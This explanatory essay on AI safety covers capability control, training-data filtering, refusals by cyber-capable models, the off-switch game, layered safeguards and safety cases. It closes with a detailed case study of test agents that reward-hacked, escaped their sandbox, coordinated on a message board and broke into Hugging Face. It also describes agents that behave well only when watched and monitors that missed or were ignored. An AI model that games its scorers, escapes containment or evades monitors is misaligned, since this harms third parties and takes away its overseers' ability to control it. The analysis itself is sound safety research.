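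Limited release has no counterpart in Bostrom's list because it restricts people rather than the AI. He asked what a superintelligence might do on its own, whereas a developer today also has to consider customers with bad intentions.

Changes to a model's abilities are in its weights, so they are copied along with the weights, while permissions and user accounts are not. Developers who publish their models' weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and whoever runs a copy decides what it may connect to and who may use it. For these "open-weight" models, limiting abilities is almost the only kind of capability control left to the developer.

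A way to stop a system is useful even if nobody knows in advance what will go wrong, but it can also interrupt good work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that automatically halt GPT-6 Astra when its reasoning or actions look unauthorised. ChatGPT users may then be able to review the action and let it continue, but tasks sent to the model by another company's software just stop. OpenAI warns that the monitors will sometimes halt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

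### A model that never read the biology

Filtering removes texts on a dangerous subject from the training data, so the model should not learn that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered text and the others on versions from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

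The filter had two steps. The first searched every document for terms from a list that another AI model had compiled from 24,453 specialist papers. If a document contained two or more of these terms, a small classifier then checked whether the text was about the unwanted subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. Using the classifier in the final training stage reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

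O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions, which experts had written to cover fairly harmless knowledge that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which a model had to rate each answer separately and couldn't compare them.

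On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions, they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge or common sense.

The more important test was whether the effect of filtering would survive further training. When developers suppress an ability after training, a few hundred steps of further training are usually enough to restore it. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology, for up to 10,000 steps, and found them more than ten times as resistant to relearning it as models with the best existing safeguards. Further training on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid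 circuit breaking, even though nobody was trying to undo it, but left the filtered models' knowledge of the biology unchanged.

This casts doubt on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model forget something it has learned. Work that O'Brien and colleagues cite suggests that later training often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain, as Hendrycks and colleagues had feared. If so, a model that has supposedly unlearned a subject may be closer to one that refuses to discuss it than to one that never studied it. Inability is then a matter of degree, and one way to measure it is to compare how much teaching the model needs with how much a model that never encountered the subject needs. The ability is gone if both need the same amount, but it was there all along if a reminder is enough to restore it.

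Filtering does not stop a model from using information that somebody gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, but no combination of safeguards withstood every test. A person who has already found the right passage also has less need of the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of the weakness by training a model without the sensitive material and connecting it to a database of that material only for trusted users. The model would be less capable by default, and the company could restore some of its ability by granting access to the database.

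The models were also small, weaker than other open models of their size, and tested only on questions of fact. The questions did not measure the other abilities needed to plan and carry out an attack. The researchers also admit that 10,000 steps is not much training for a determined group. They think assembling good training material would be harder, since the question set and its documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

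Two other research groups removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, and some of the resulting models were easier to talk into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works better on knowledge than on propensities, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so developers can withhold it. Being rude or willing to help with a harmful request takes no special knowledge, and a model may need to have read about bad behaviour to avoid it. This hypothesis fits the results so far. If it is right, developers can use filtering for capability control but can't simply transfer it to alignment.

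### Refusing and being unable

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took the alternative approach of training a model with dangerous abilities and then restricting their use. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating meant that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The public version can review and repair code but refuses to demonstrate how an attacker could exploit a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

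Vetted security professionals can get more through Daybreak, a programme with a "Blue" tier for defenders and a "Red" tier for people authorised to test systems by attacking them. In November, OpenAI began offering selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, which International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes as a version of Astra trained for authorised research on security flaws.

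ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Blue access refused every one. Astra scored 0% because it refused, so we can't tell from the score whether it was able to do the tasks.

Some of the gap may come from GPT-6 Cyber's extra training rather than from Astra's refusals. On a test of finding flaws in websites, GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% and Astra scored 32%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Cyber is better at most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". GPT-6 Cyber does seem more skilled, but by a much smaller margin than its lead on RemoteExploitBench.

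Figures for the previous generation hint at where the refusals come from. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work. Blue customers received Sol without its system-level guardrails, the safeguards that surround the model, and it still responded to only 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the version for Red customers, responded to 95%. Removing the outer safeguards made almost no difference, so the model's own training must have accounted for nearly all the refusals. The outer safeguards may still catch requests that the model fails to refuse.

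These measures fall into different subfields depending on whether they rely on the model's dispositions. If Astra had different dispositions, it would answer the dangerous request, so its refusal belongs to alignment, or to robustness if the question is whether the refusal holds up against a disguised request. The outer safeguards and the vetting of customers don't depend on the model's dispositions, so they are capability control. All these measures look the same to a member of the public, who gets no answer in each case. The model has the ability to answer, but the system as a whole doesn't offer that ability to everyone.

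The distinction starts to matter when a safeguard fails. In tests designed to persuade the models to break their rules, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests and Sol 59%. The tests were deliberately difficult and other safeguards back up the refusals, so these are not rates for ordinary use. Astra is also better at hacking. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. A model that refuses more often can still be more dangerous if its answers are good enough. By contrast, the filtered biology models did not refuse the questions on the harder test, but their answers were no better than guesses.

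Making a model unable to do something affects every user. If OpenAI had somehow kept Astra from learning to find security flaws, the people who repair those flaws would have lost a tool too. Refusals and vetting let a company decide who gets help, though it may decide wrongly. Some security researchers complain that the limits on the Blue tier leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA.

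GPT-6 Cyber also shows that ability and good behaviour can increase together. OpenAI rated its cyber abilities as more dangerous than those of GPT-5.6 Cyber, but reports that without safety instructions from its operator, the model went outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for the older model. If these figures are accurate, the newer model needs tighter control over who may use it, but there is less reason to worry that it will attack the wrong target by itself.

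### The off-switch game

An off switch is capability control, but whether an agent leaves it alone depends on the agent's disposition. An agent that cares only about ordering drugs has a reason to interfere with the switch, even without an instinct for survival, because it can't order drugs after someone has switched it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a simple model to work out when an agent would have a reason to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and shutdown. In the model, a robot considering an action can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is.

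Suppose the hospital's agent is considering a bulk order of a drug. The order will be worth +10 to the hospital if the wards need the drug and −10 if it expires on the shelf. The agent assigns these outcomes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A pharmacist knows which one will happen.

acting at once = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

switching itself off = 0

deferring to a perfect pharmacist = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

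Deferring is best because a perfect pharmacist allows the good order and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot never does worse by deferring to a human who always decides correctly. It does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks.

Real pharmacists make mistakes. Let e be the probability that this one decides wrongly, either stopping a good order or allowing a bad one.

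deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−10) = 6 − 10e

If she errs 10% of the time, deferring is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and if she errs more often than that, an agent devoted to the hospital's interests will bypass her. (In the original model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Here the stakes are 10 either way, so a single error rate is enough.)

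The 40% threshold is the agent's own estimate of the chance that the order is bad.

acting at once = 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

deferring = 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10p − 10e

Deferring beats acting only if the pharmacist's error rate, e, is lower than 1 − p, the probability the agent assigns to its order being bad. An agent that is 99% sure of its order will bypass any pharmacist who errs more than 1% of the time, even if its confidence is unjustified. An overconfident agent is therefore hard to correct.

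A system should sometimes bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch, because its task is clear and a toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Making every agent very unsure of itself has a drawback, because an agent that can't tell good orders from bad ones has nothing useful to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the agent has to choose between. They covered only a single decision, in which the human is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could find out about the order in some other way, it might have a reason to disable the switch first, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's response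 as a message to the agent, and finds that the human has no incentive to lie in it.

A more basic limitation is that the game assumes the robot is trying to serve the human, which makes it aligned by Christiano's definition from the start. The agent that cares only about a low invoice total has no doubts that a pharmacist could settle, and if she wants to add the antivenom to the order, that would only raise the total. The game therefore explains why a well-meaning agent would accept correction of its mistakes, but it gives no reason to expect the same from an agent with the wrong goal, for which the switch matters most.

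In earlier work, Soares and colleagues tried to add a willingness to be switched off to whatever goal an agent already had. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this achieved at most an agent that was indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. Installing a switch is easier than getting an agent to leave it alone. That second task is a problem about the agent's motives, even though its purpose is to keep a tool of capability control working.

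### Whether capability control can only supplement alignment

Bostrom regarded capability control as temporary. He argues in chapter 12 of *Superintelligence* that people can't restrain a superintelligence forever, so they need to give it suitable values. The argument that capability control can only supplement alignment can be set out like this:

1. A limit protects people only while the system can't get round it and nobody removes it.
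2. As systems become more capable, they get better at getting round limits, until the limits no longer hold.
3. Limits strict enough to hold make a system less useful, so people have a reason to loosen them.
4. Limits do not change what a system is trying to do, so a misaligned system that gets free of them will pursue its wrong goal.
5. Therefore, capability control cannot keep a very capable and useful system safe indefinitely unless the system is also aligned.

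The first premise is hard to dispute, and OpenAI's agents illustrated it in July 2026 when they got out of a supposedly isolated test. The second depends on what people build. A hospital that keeps the same agent for ten years has no reason to expect that anything the agent learns will make its payment limit stop working. The second premise is about a succession of ever stronger systems, and someone who thinks companies should stop short of superintelligence can reject it. So far, though, companies have kept building stronger models. Astra solved two and a half times as many of Irregular's challenges as its predecessor. Those challenges test skill at breaking into computers, which is much the same skill a model would need to escape from one. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the hardest group.

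Some limits arguably don't depend on safeguards that a system could defeat, since a model that never learned a subject has no safeguard to bypass. But the filtered models could use the missing knowledge as soon as someone gave it to them, and a sufficiently capable system might find it or work it out. Filtering seems most secure for models that are not yet good enough at research to fill the gap themselves.

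The third premise is strongest for Bostrom's boxes, since a superintelligence that can only answer yes or no would be of limited use. Stunting has a similar problem, because it is hard to leave a system capable enough to be useful but unable to improve itself. *Superintelligence 13*, a post written for an online reading group on the book, also warns that boxes, stunting and tripwires only stall a system, and that while its owners hold it back, somebody less careful may build an unrestricted one that overtakes it. More precise limits needn't reduce a system's usefulness so much. Filtering had no visible effect on the biology models' other abilities, and the public version of Astra is useful for many things besides breaking into computers.

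The post acknowledges that its view may be too pessimistic. A delay is valuable if people use it well, and a restricted system might help them find a more lasting solution. It is less clear how far they could rely on that help, since a misaligned system could do the work badly on purpose and its overseers might not be able to tell.

The fourth premise is true by definition for pure capability control, and the argument shows that limits are not enough without alignment. Alignment also needs limits, because an aligned system can still serve a malicious operator or make a serious mistake. Nobody can yet confirm that a very capable system is aligned, so limits also protect people in case it isn't. The argument therefore doesn't establish that alignment is the more fundamental of the two, as the word "supplement" implies it is.

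The temporary nature of capability control also does less to distinguish it from alignment than it seems to. In a commentary published by the technology-ethics institute IEET, John Danaher points out that, for Bostrom, both kinds of method have to be in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because it may be impossible to constrain afterwards. People can't count on a second chance if they fail to align the system in time or if its confinement fails.

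OpenAI takes a position close to Bostrom's on the monitors that halt Astra. It writes that these safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable, and that it wants future models to be aligned well enough never to trigger them. But although OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date in the same announcement, it still added the monitors and limited who could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

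## How the four combine to lower a risk

A hospital might rely on an imperfect reward function, a log that someone reads on Fridays and a payment limit to make its AI system safer. None of these safeguards is good enough alone. How well they protect the hospital together depends on which part of the risk each one lowers and whether they tend to fail at the same time.

### Prevalence, exposure and effect

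In an appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues explain how their areas of research reduce risk. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, and

risk = prevalence of the hazard × exposure to it × its harmful effect

Hendrycks and colleagues use a wet floor as their example. A fan dries the floor sooner, which they compare to systemic safety, the area that deals with a system's surroundings. A warning sign corresponds to monitoring, since it reduces people's exposure if they heed it. Youth corresponds to robustness, since a young adult who slips is less likely to be badly hurt than an elderly person. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no comparison for alignment and write only that it makes systems "inherently less hazardous", so we might add a cleaning machine that leaves less water behind.

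Suppose the hospital's agent omits a drug that a ward will need from 20 orders a year. The pharmacists who check the orders miss a quarter of these omissions, and each one they miss costs the hospital $10,000 on average.

risk = 20 × 0.25 × $10,000 = $50,000 a year

Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk, and the hospital can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. But changing one factor can change another. Suppose the developers train the agent against the program that helps pharmacists spot omissions. The number of bad orders falls from 20 to 10, but the agent has partly learned to make omissions that the program doesn't detect. The share overlooked rises from 25% to 60%, so the number overlooked rises from 5 to 6.

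risk = 10 × 0.60 × $10,000 = $60,000 a year

The agent now makes half as many bad orders, and the hospital is worse off.

The wet floor example also obscures a change in the AI system's role. The system corresponds to the person who might slip when Hendrycks and colleagues write that robustness makes systems less vulnerable, but to the floor when they write that alignment makes systems less hazardous. The hospital's agent can be in either role.

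| | A fraudster sends forged invoices | The agent omits drugs to save money |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard | The invoices | The agent's orders |
| Who or what is exposed | The agent | The patients |
| Lower prevalence | Fewer fraudsters, which is a job for the police | Alignment |
| Lower exposure | Monitoring, if a filter catches invoices before the agent sees them | Monitoring, if a pharmacist catches orders before they go out |
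| Smaller effect | Robustness, if the agent refuses to pay | Spare stock on the wards |

Alignment and robustness lower different risks, or the same risk at different points in the chain of events that leads to it, so they usually aren't multiplied together in the same calculation.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't match areas to factors strictly either. In another table they mark which of their twelve research problems help with each of five kinds of hazard, such as rare events, adversaries and hazards that nobody has identified. Anomaly detection is the only problem they mark for all five. They mark adversarial robustness for two kinds, and learning human values only for hazards that people have identified but don't fully understand. This is a rough judgement from 2021, but it gives a reason to combine the areas that isn't in the formula, which is that anomaly detection may catch a danger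 nobody had thought to train against.

### A place for capability control

Capability control is missing from the formula because it wasn't one of the four areas. Adding it is awkward because different kinds of capability control lower different factors.

| Measure | Factor it mainly lowers | Wet-floor equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering dangerous subjects out of the training data | Prevalence | A cleaning method that uses no water |
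| Isolating the agent from the internet | Exposure | A locked door to the corridor |
| Vetting the people who may use the model | Exposure | A key for the staff who have proper shoes |
| Stopping the agent after three odd payments | Exposure, because it shortens the time at risk | Closing the corridor after the first fall |
| Refusing payments above $5,000 | Effect | A soft floor |

Some of these measures could go in another row. A model that was not trained on text about nerve agents might be just as likely to try to help a poisoner, in which case filtering makes its help less harmful but does not make the hazard rarer. Still, the five measures cannot all go under one factor. The $5,000 limit does not reduce the number of forged bills or the chance that the agent mistakes one for a real bill, and a locked door does not protect a person who is already inside.

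The reason seems to be that the other areas each have a typical effect on risk, while capability control methods share only that they don't depend on the system's motives. Under the formula, it also looks odd that Hendrycks and colleagues classify removing dangerous abilities as monitoring, since removing one makes the system less hazardous, which is the effect they assign to alignment.

### Layers, and what they have in common

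Engineers call the use of several overlapping safeguards defence in depth. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists three that OpenAI relies on: monitoring, alignment, and security measures that limit what a system can reach or affect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the balance between them changes over a model's life. During training, when nobody knows how well aligned the model is, the company relies on isolation and monitoring. Once people are using the model for real work, it needs more access, so the company has to rely more on alignment and the controls built into the product.

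The appeal of layers is easy to calculate. Take 1,000 situations in which an agent could do serious harm, and three layers that each fail to prevent it in 100 of them. If the failures are independent, meaning that one layer's failure makes another's no more likely, then

all three fail = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one situation in 1,000. Three mediocre safeguards have become a very good one.

Now suppose that half of each layer's failures come from a single cause that occurs in 50 of the 1,000 situations and makes all three layers fail each time. Each layer still fails 100 times, 50 from the common cause and 50 in the other 950 situations, where its failure rate is 50/950, or about 5.3%.

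all three fail = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

The combined failure rate is now about 5%, fifty times higher than before. Yet separate tests of the layers would show a 10% failure rate for each in both cases. The difference appears only when all the layers are tested together on the same situations, including ones where the common cause is present.

Adding a fourth layer with the same 10% failure rate and the same weakness as the first three would still leave the overall failure rate at about 5%. Adding one that fails half the time, but for unrelated reasons, would cut it to about 2.5%.

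Several common causes seem plausible for AI systems:

- The system behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. It passes the alignment tests, gives the monitor nothing to flag, and leaves the walls of its sandbox alone while the developers are checking them. The sandbox is no weaker than before, but its owners have learned less about it than they think.
- The safeguards share a component. The model that monitors the agent may come from the same family and have the same blind spots, or two barriers may depend on one server.
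- Somebody switches several safeguards off together, for instance to find out what a model can do without them.
- The developers use the monitor's signal as a training reward, so that whatever slips past the training also slips past the monitor.

A general rise in ability may be another, since a more capable model can be better at both hiding its reasoning and escaping. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have proposed agreed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Under their proposal, a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each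 set threshold, and the test for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

This is an unusual use of capability control, because its purpose is to keep the other layers working. Ability is hard to measure in practice. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

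Even truly independent layers give less protection against an agent than against an accident, because agents can try again. If 1,200 agents each make one attempt and each has a 0.1% chance of getting through, then

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 70%

and the one that succeeds may tell the others how.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to older safety-critical industries. A safety case requires the developer to explain how the safeguards together are supposed to make the system safe enough, which readers would have to guess from a list of safeguards.

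*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a safety case for an AI system can use. The last column matches them to the subfields.

| Argument | Its claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Limits on ability |
| Control | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe given the measures around it | Limits on access, and monitoring |
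| Trustworthiness | The system could do great harm but behaves well | Alignment and robustness |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers assert that the system is safe | Alignment and robustness of the advisers |

Capability control takes up two rows, one for what a model is able to do and one for what its surroundings let it do, as in the previous section. Monitoring plays a part in every row. An inability argument rests on capability evaluations, and a trustworthiness argument needs evidence about the model's behaviour outside staged tests.

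Clymer and colleagues arrange the arguments by how powerful the AI is, from inability for the weakest systems to deference for the strongest. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) explains why developers can't keep relying on inability arguments. Early safety cases would probably depend on them because their methods were relatively well established, but they stop working once a system has the dangerous ability. The other three kinds had no well-established methods in 2024, and nobody had tested them under real conditions. Inability arguments have already stopped working for cybersecurity. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", so it could hardly argue that the model was unable to do serious damage.

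On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which a company would write a safety case before starting reinforcement learning on a frontier model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes its three pillars as alignment training, containment and monitoring. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review the case and each could veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run would answer for the case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

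Some of the technical advice would help keep the pillars independent, whether or not OpenAI sees it that way. Developers should hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, which helps keep that reasoning useful to monitors. They should store records of agents' actions in a form that no one can alter, which protects an investigation even if an agent has got past the other safeguards. They should also attack their own sandboxes using partly trained versions of the models that the sandboxes have to hold.

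The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings unexpected behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure the plan would be enough but thought fully implementing it would be a huge improvement on current practice.

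A case built from all three pillars would also need an argument that they don't fail together, which may be the hardest part to supply. A developer can test a sandbox and a monitor separately, but to show that no common cause defeats both, it has to rule out causes nobody has thought of. What happened at OpenAI two months before the guidelines suggests how many there can be.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

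In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents taking the test were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from one another. Starting on 8 July, some reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

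On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the whole episode, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which focused on the week of the attack. For the METR report, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

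The METR investigation covered how the agents behaved and why. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators. The following account of monitoring and containment therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, though the company hired outside advisers to validate its key findings. METR's researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

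The alignment failure is the best documented. The agents were supposed to demonstrate a skill, but many tried to get a passing score by other means. OpenAI found that training had encouraged this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Across one of the training runs that produced the main model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often. This is reward hacking. By the rule from the section on robustness, it is a specification fault, because the unwanted behaviour scored well.

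OpenAI's report emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to the tasks on Hugging Face, whereas METR's concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both motives are misaligned with what OpenAI intended. Within hours, the agents had found a way to generate the right answers, but they attacked Hugging Face because they believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

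Robustness failed as well, though the evidence is more mixed. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these were unintentionally impossible. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that worked for a long time on an impossible task, then found messages from hundreds of others, was in a situation unlike most of its training. OpenAI reports that the messages drew models away from their goal. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about the products, but the models' good behaviour isn't robust when it depends so heavily on the instructions and software around them.

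However, the agents had met some of these conditions before. They had been leaving notes for one another during training since May, and training sometimes rewarded the cooperation. To that extent, they were applying learned behavior in a new setting. OpenAI's plan to make agents resist messages from unverified sources sounds like robustness work, but OpenAI's report lists it under alignment.

The word "monitoring" covers several tasks, including detecting unusual activity, understanding what it means and responding to it. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity. Staff traced it to agents in the ExploitGym test, which were using a shared internal service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, another alarm led staff to find that agents had taken over the service with an administrator's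 powers. Staff shut the service down, made repairs and let the tests resume on 7 July. The people in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

The detectors had worked, at least in part, but staff did not heed their warnings. Frequent false alarms would partly excuse this, but the reports don't establish that they were the reason. OpenAI also had programs that read its models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its employees and not on research tests like this one. As a result, no monitor was reading the text in which the agents openly discussed their plans.

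Capability control failed in two ways. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could all reach the shared internal service, which had flaws its makers didn't know about. OpenAI had also left off the safeguards that surround its public models, including a reviewer model that checks risky actions before they happen, because the test was meant to measure what the models could do without them. The company later ran the reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined.

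None of the four covers how the agents got into Hugging Face. They used passwords and access keys that its users had left in public view, and they exploited weaknesses in its own servers. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a systemic safety problem.

### How the failures fed one another

These failures were connected. The sandbox already had its leak while the main model was in training, so training could reward agents for using it, and a containment fault became an alignment fault. Better monitoring of that training might have revealed the habit of using the leak in May, before the model took the test. A single decision, to test the models at full strength, removed several safeguards on the same day.

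OpenAI's report similarly calls for multiple, overlapping and independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them at once. OpenAI has since put separate barriers around each sandbox and around the whole cluster of computers.

Commentators and investigators have labeled the incident differently. METR called it a misalignment incident. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives its label in the title. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment had failed as much as security. One way to test a label is to imagine the incident with only the fault it names removed.

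| If only this had held | What would probably have happened in July | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Agents report that their tasks are impossible | A leaky sandbox and alarms that nobody acts on |
| Robustness | Fewer agents join in, but some still cheat out of habit | All the other faults |
| Monitoring, with a prompt response | Staff stop the test before the break-in | Agents that cheat, in a leaky sandbox |
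| Capability control | Agents cheat inside the sandbox and harm no one else | Agents that cheat, and reasoning that no monitor reads |

Any of three of the four repairs would probably have prevented the break-in on its own, which is why each label has defenders. But if OpenAI had accepted one label and made only that repair, it would still have had faults that could cause another incident.

The IANS label also shows a gap in the usual list of four. Deciding to stop a test after an alarm connects monitoring to capability control but belongs to neither. OpenAI's plan of action after the incident has four parts: containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. It differs from the usual list by having a separate part for incident response instead of robustness.

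OpenAI has since tested its repaired monitoring by replaying the incident. The new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to The Tribune's late-October report *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. The replay is weak evidence that the system would catch the next attack, because OpenAI designed it after seeing this one. An early alert would also have achieved little under the old practices, since staff received one in June and let the test continue. The change in the rules may matter more. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. According to Help Net Security, the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

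The escape of 20 September, when a research model reached a public chatbot, was a better test. The Tribune reports that monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days. In July, the alarm that finally led the company to stop the test came 11 days after agents first reached the internet. The comparison is not exact, because the September escape was much smaller. But the term "sandbox escape" fits both events equally well and leaves out the quicker detection and response that probably did most to keep the second one small.

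## Other ways of dividing AI safety

OpenAI's repair plan after the break-in at Hugging Face used headings close to the popular list. Other researchers' headings differ much more, usually because they serve a different purpose. An engineer tracing a fault needs a list of causes, while a government deciding what to check before and after a model's release needs a list of stages.

### Where the design went wrong

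*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) covers accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from errors in building a machine-learning system. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong, and illustrates its five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

The designer may have written down the wrong objective. A cleaning robot might then knock over a vase because this lets it clean faster, which is a side effect, or disable its own vision because it is rewarded for seeing no mess, which is reward hacking. Pursuing such an objective does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

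In other cases the designer can judge whether the robot did well, but it isn't practical to do so often. For example, the robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones. Asking the office staff whether they have lost anything would help, but they won't put up with the question all day. Amodei and colleagues call this problem scalable oversight. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) restates it in terms of the resources needed to evaluate the objective frequently and monitor how well the system is doing, so this problem includes some of what the popular list calls monitoring.

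Even with the right objective, the robot may learn from too little experience or from badly chosen examples. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (the problem of safe exploration), or use habits learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

In the hospital example, the order without the antivenom belongs under wrong objectives. The forged invoice is closest to distributional shift, since the simulated pharmacy contained no forgeries, although Amodei and colleagues treat security as a separate topic. The unread log and the missing spending limit didn't make the agent do anything wrong, but they let the damage grow. Reading the log and limiting spending are safeguards that help whatever the cause, so they have no obvious place in a list of causes.

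Amodei and colleagues do discuss limiting a robot's power, but as a way of improving its objective. A penalty for influence could discourage the robot from carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it had no plan to use the water there. This resembles capability control, but it would do nothing to a robot that didn't care about the penalty. Influence is also hard to measure. One existing measure, called empowerment, counts in bits how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. If the robot stands beside a button that cuts the power to a million homes, it can choose between two outcomes, so

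empowerment = log₂ 2 = 1 bit

which is no more than it would get from the switch on a desk lamp.

### Who means harm

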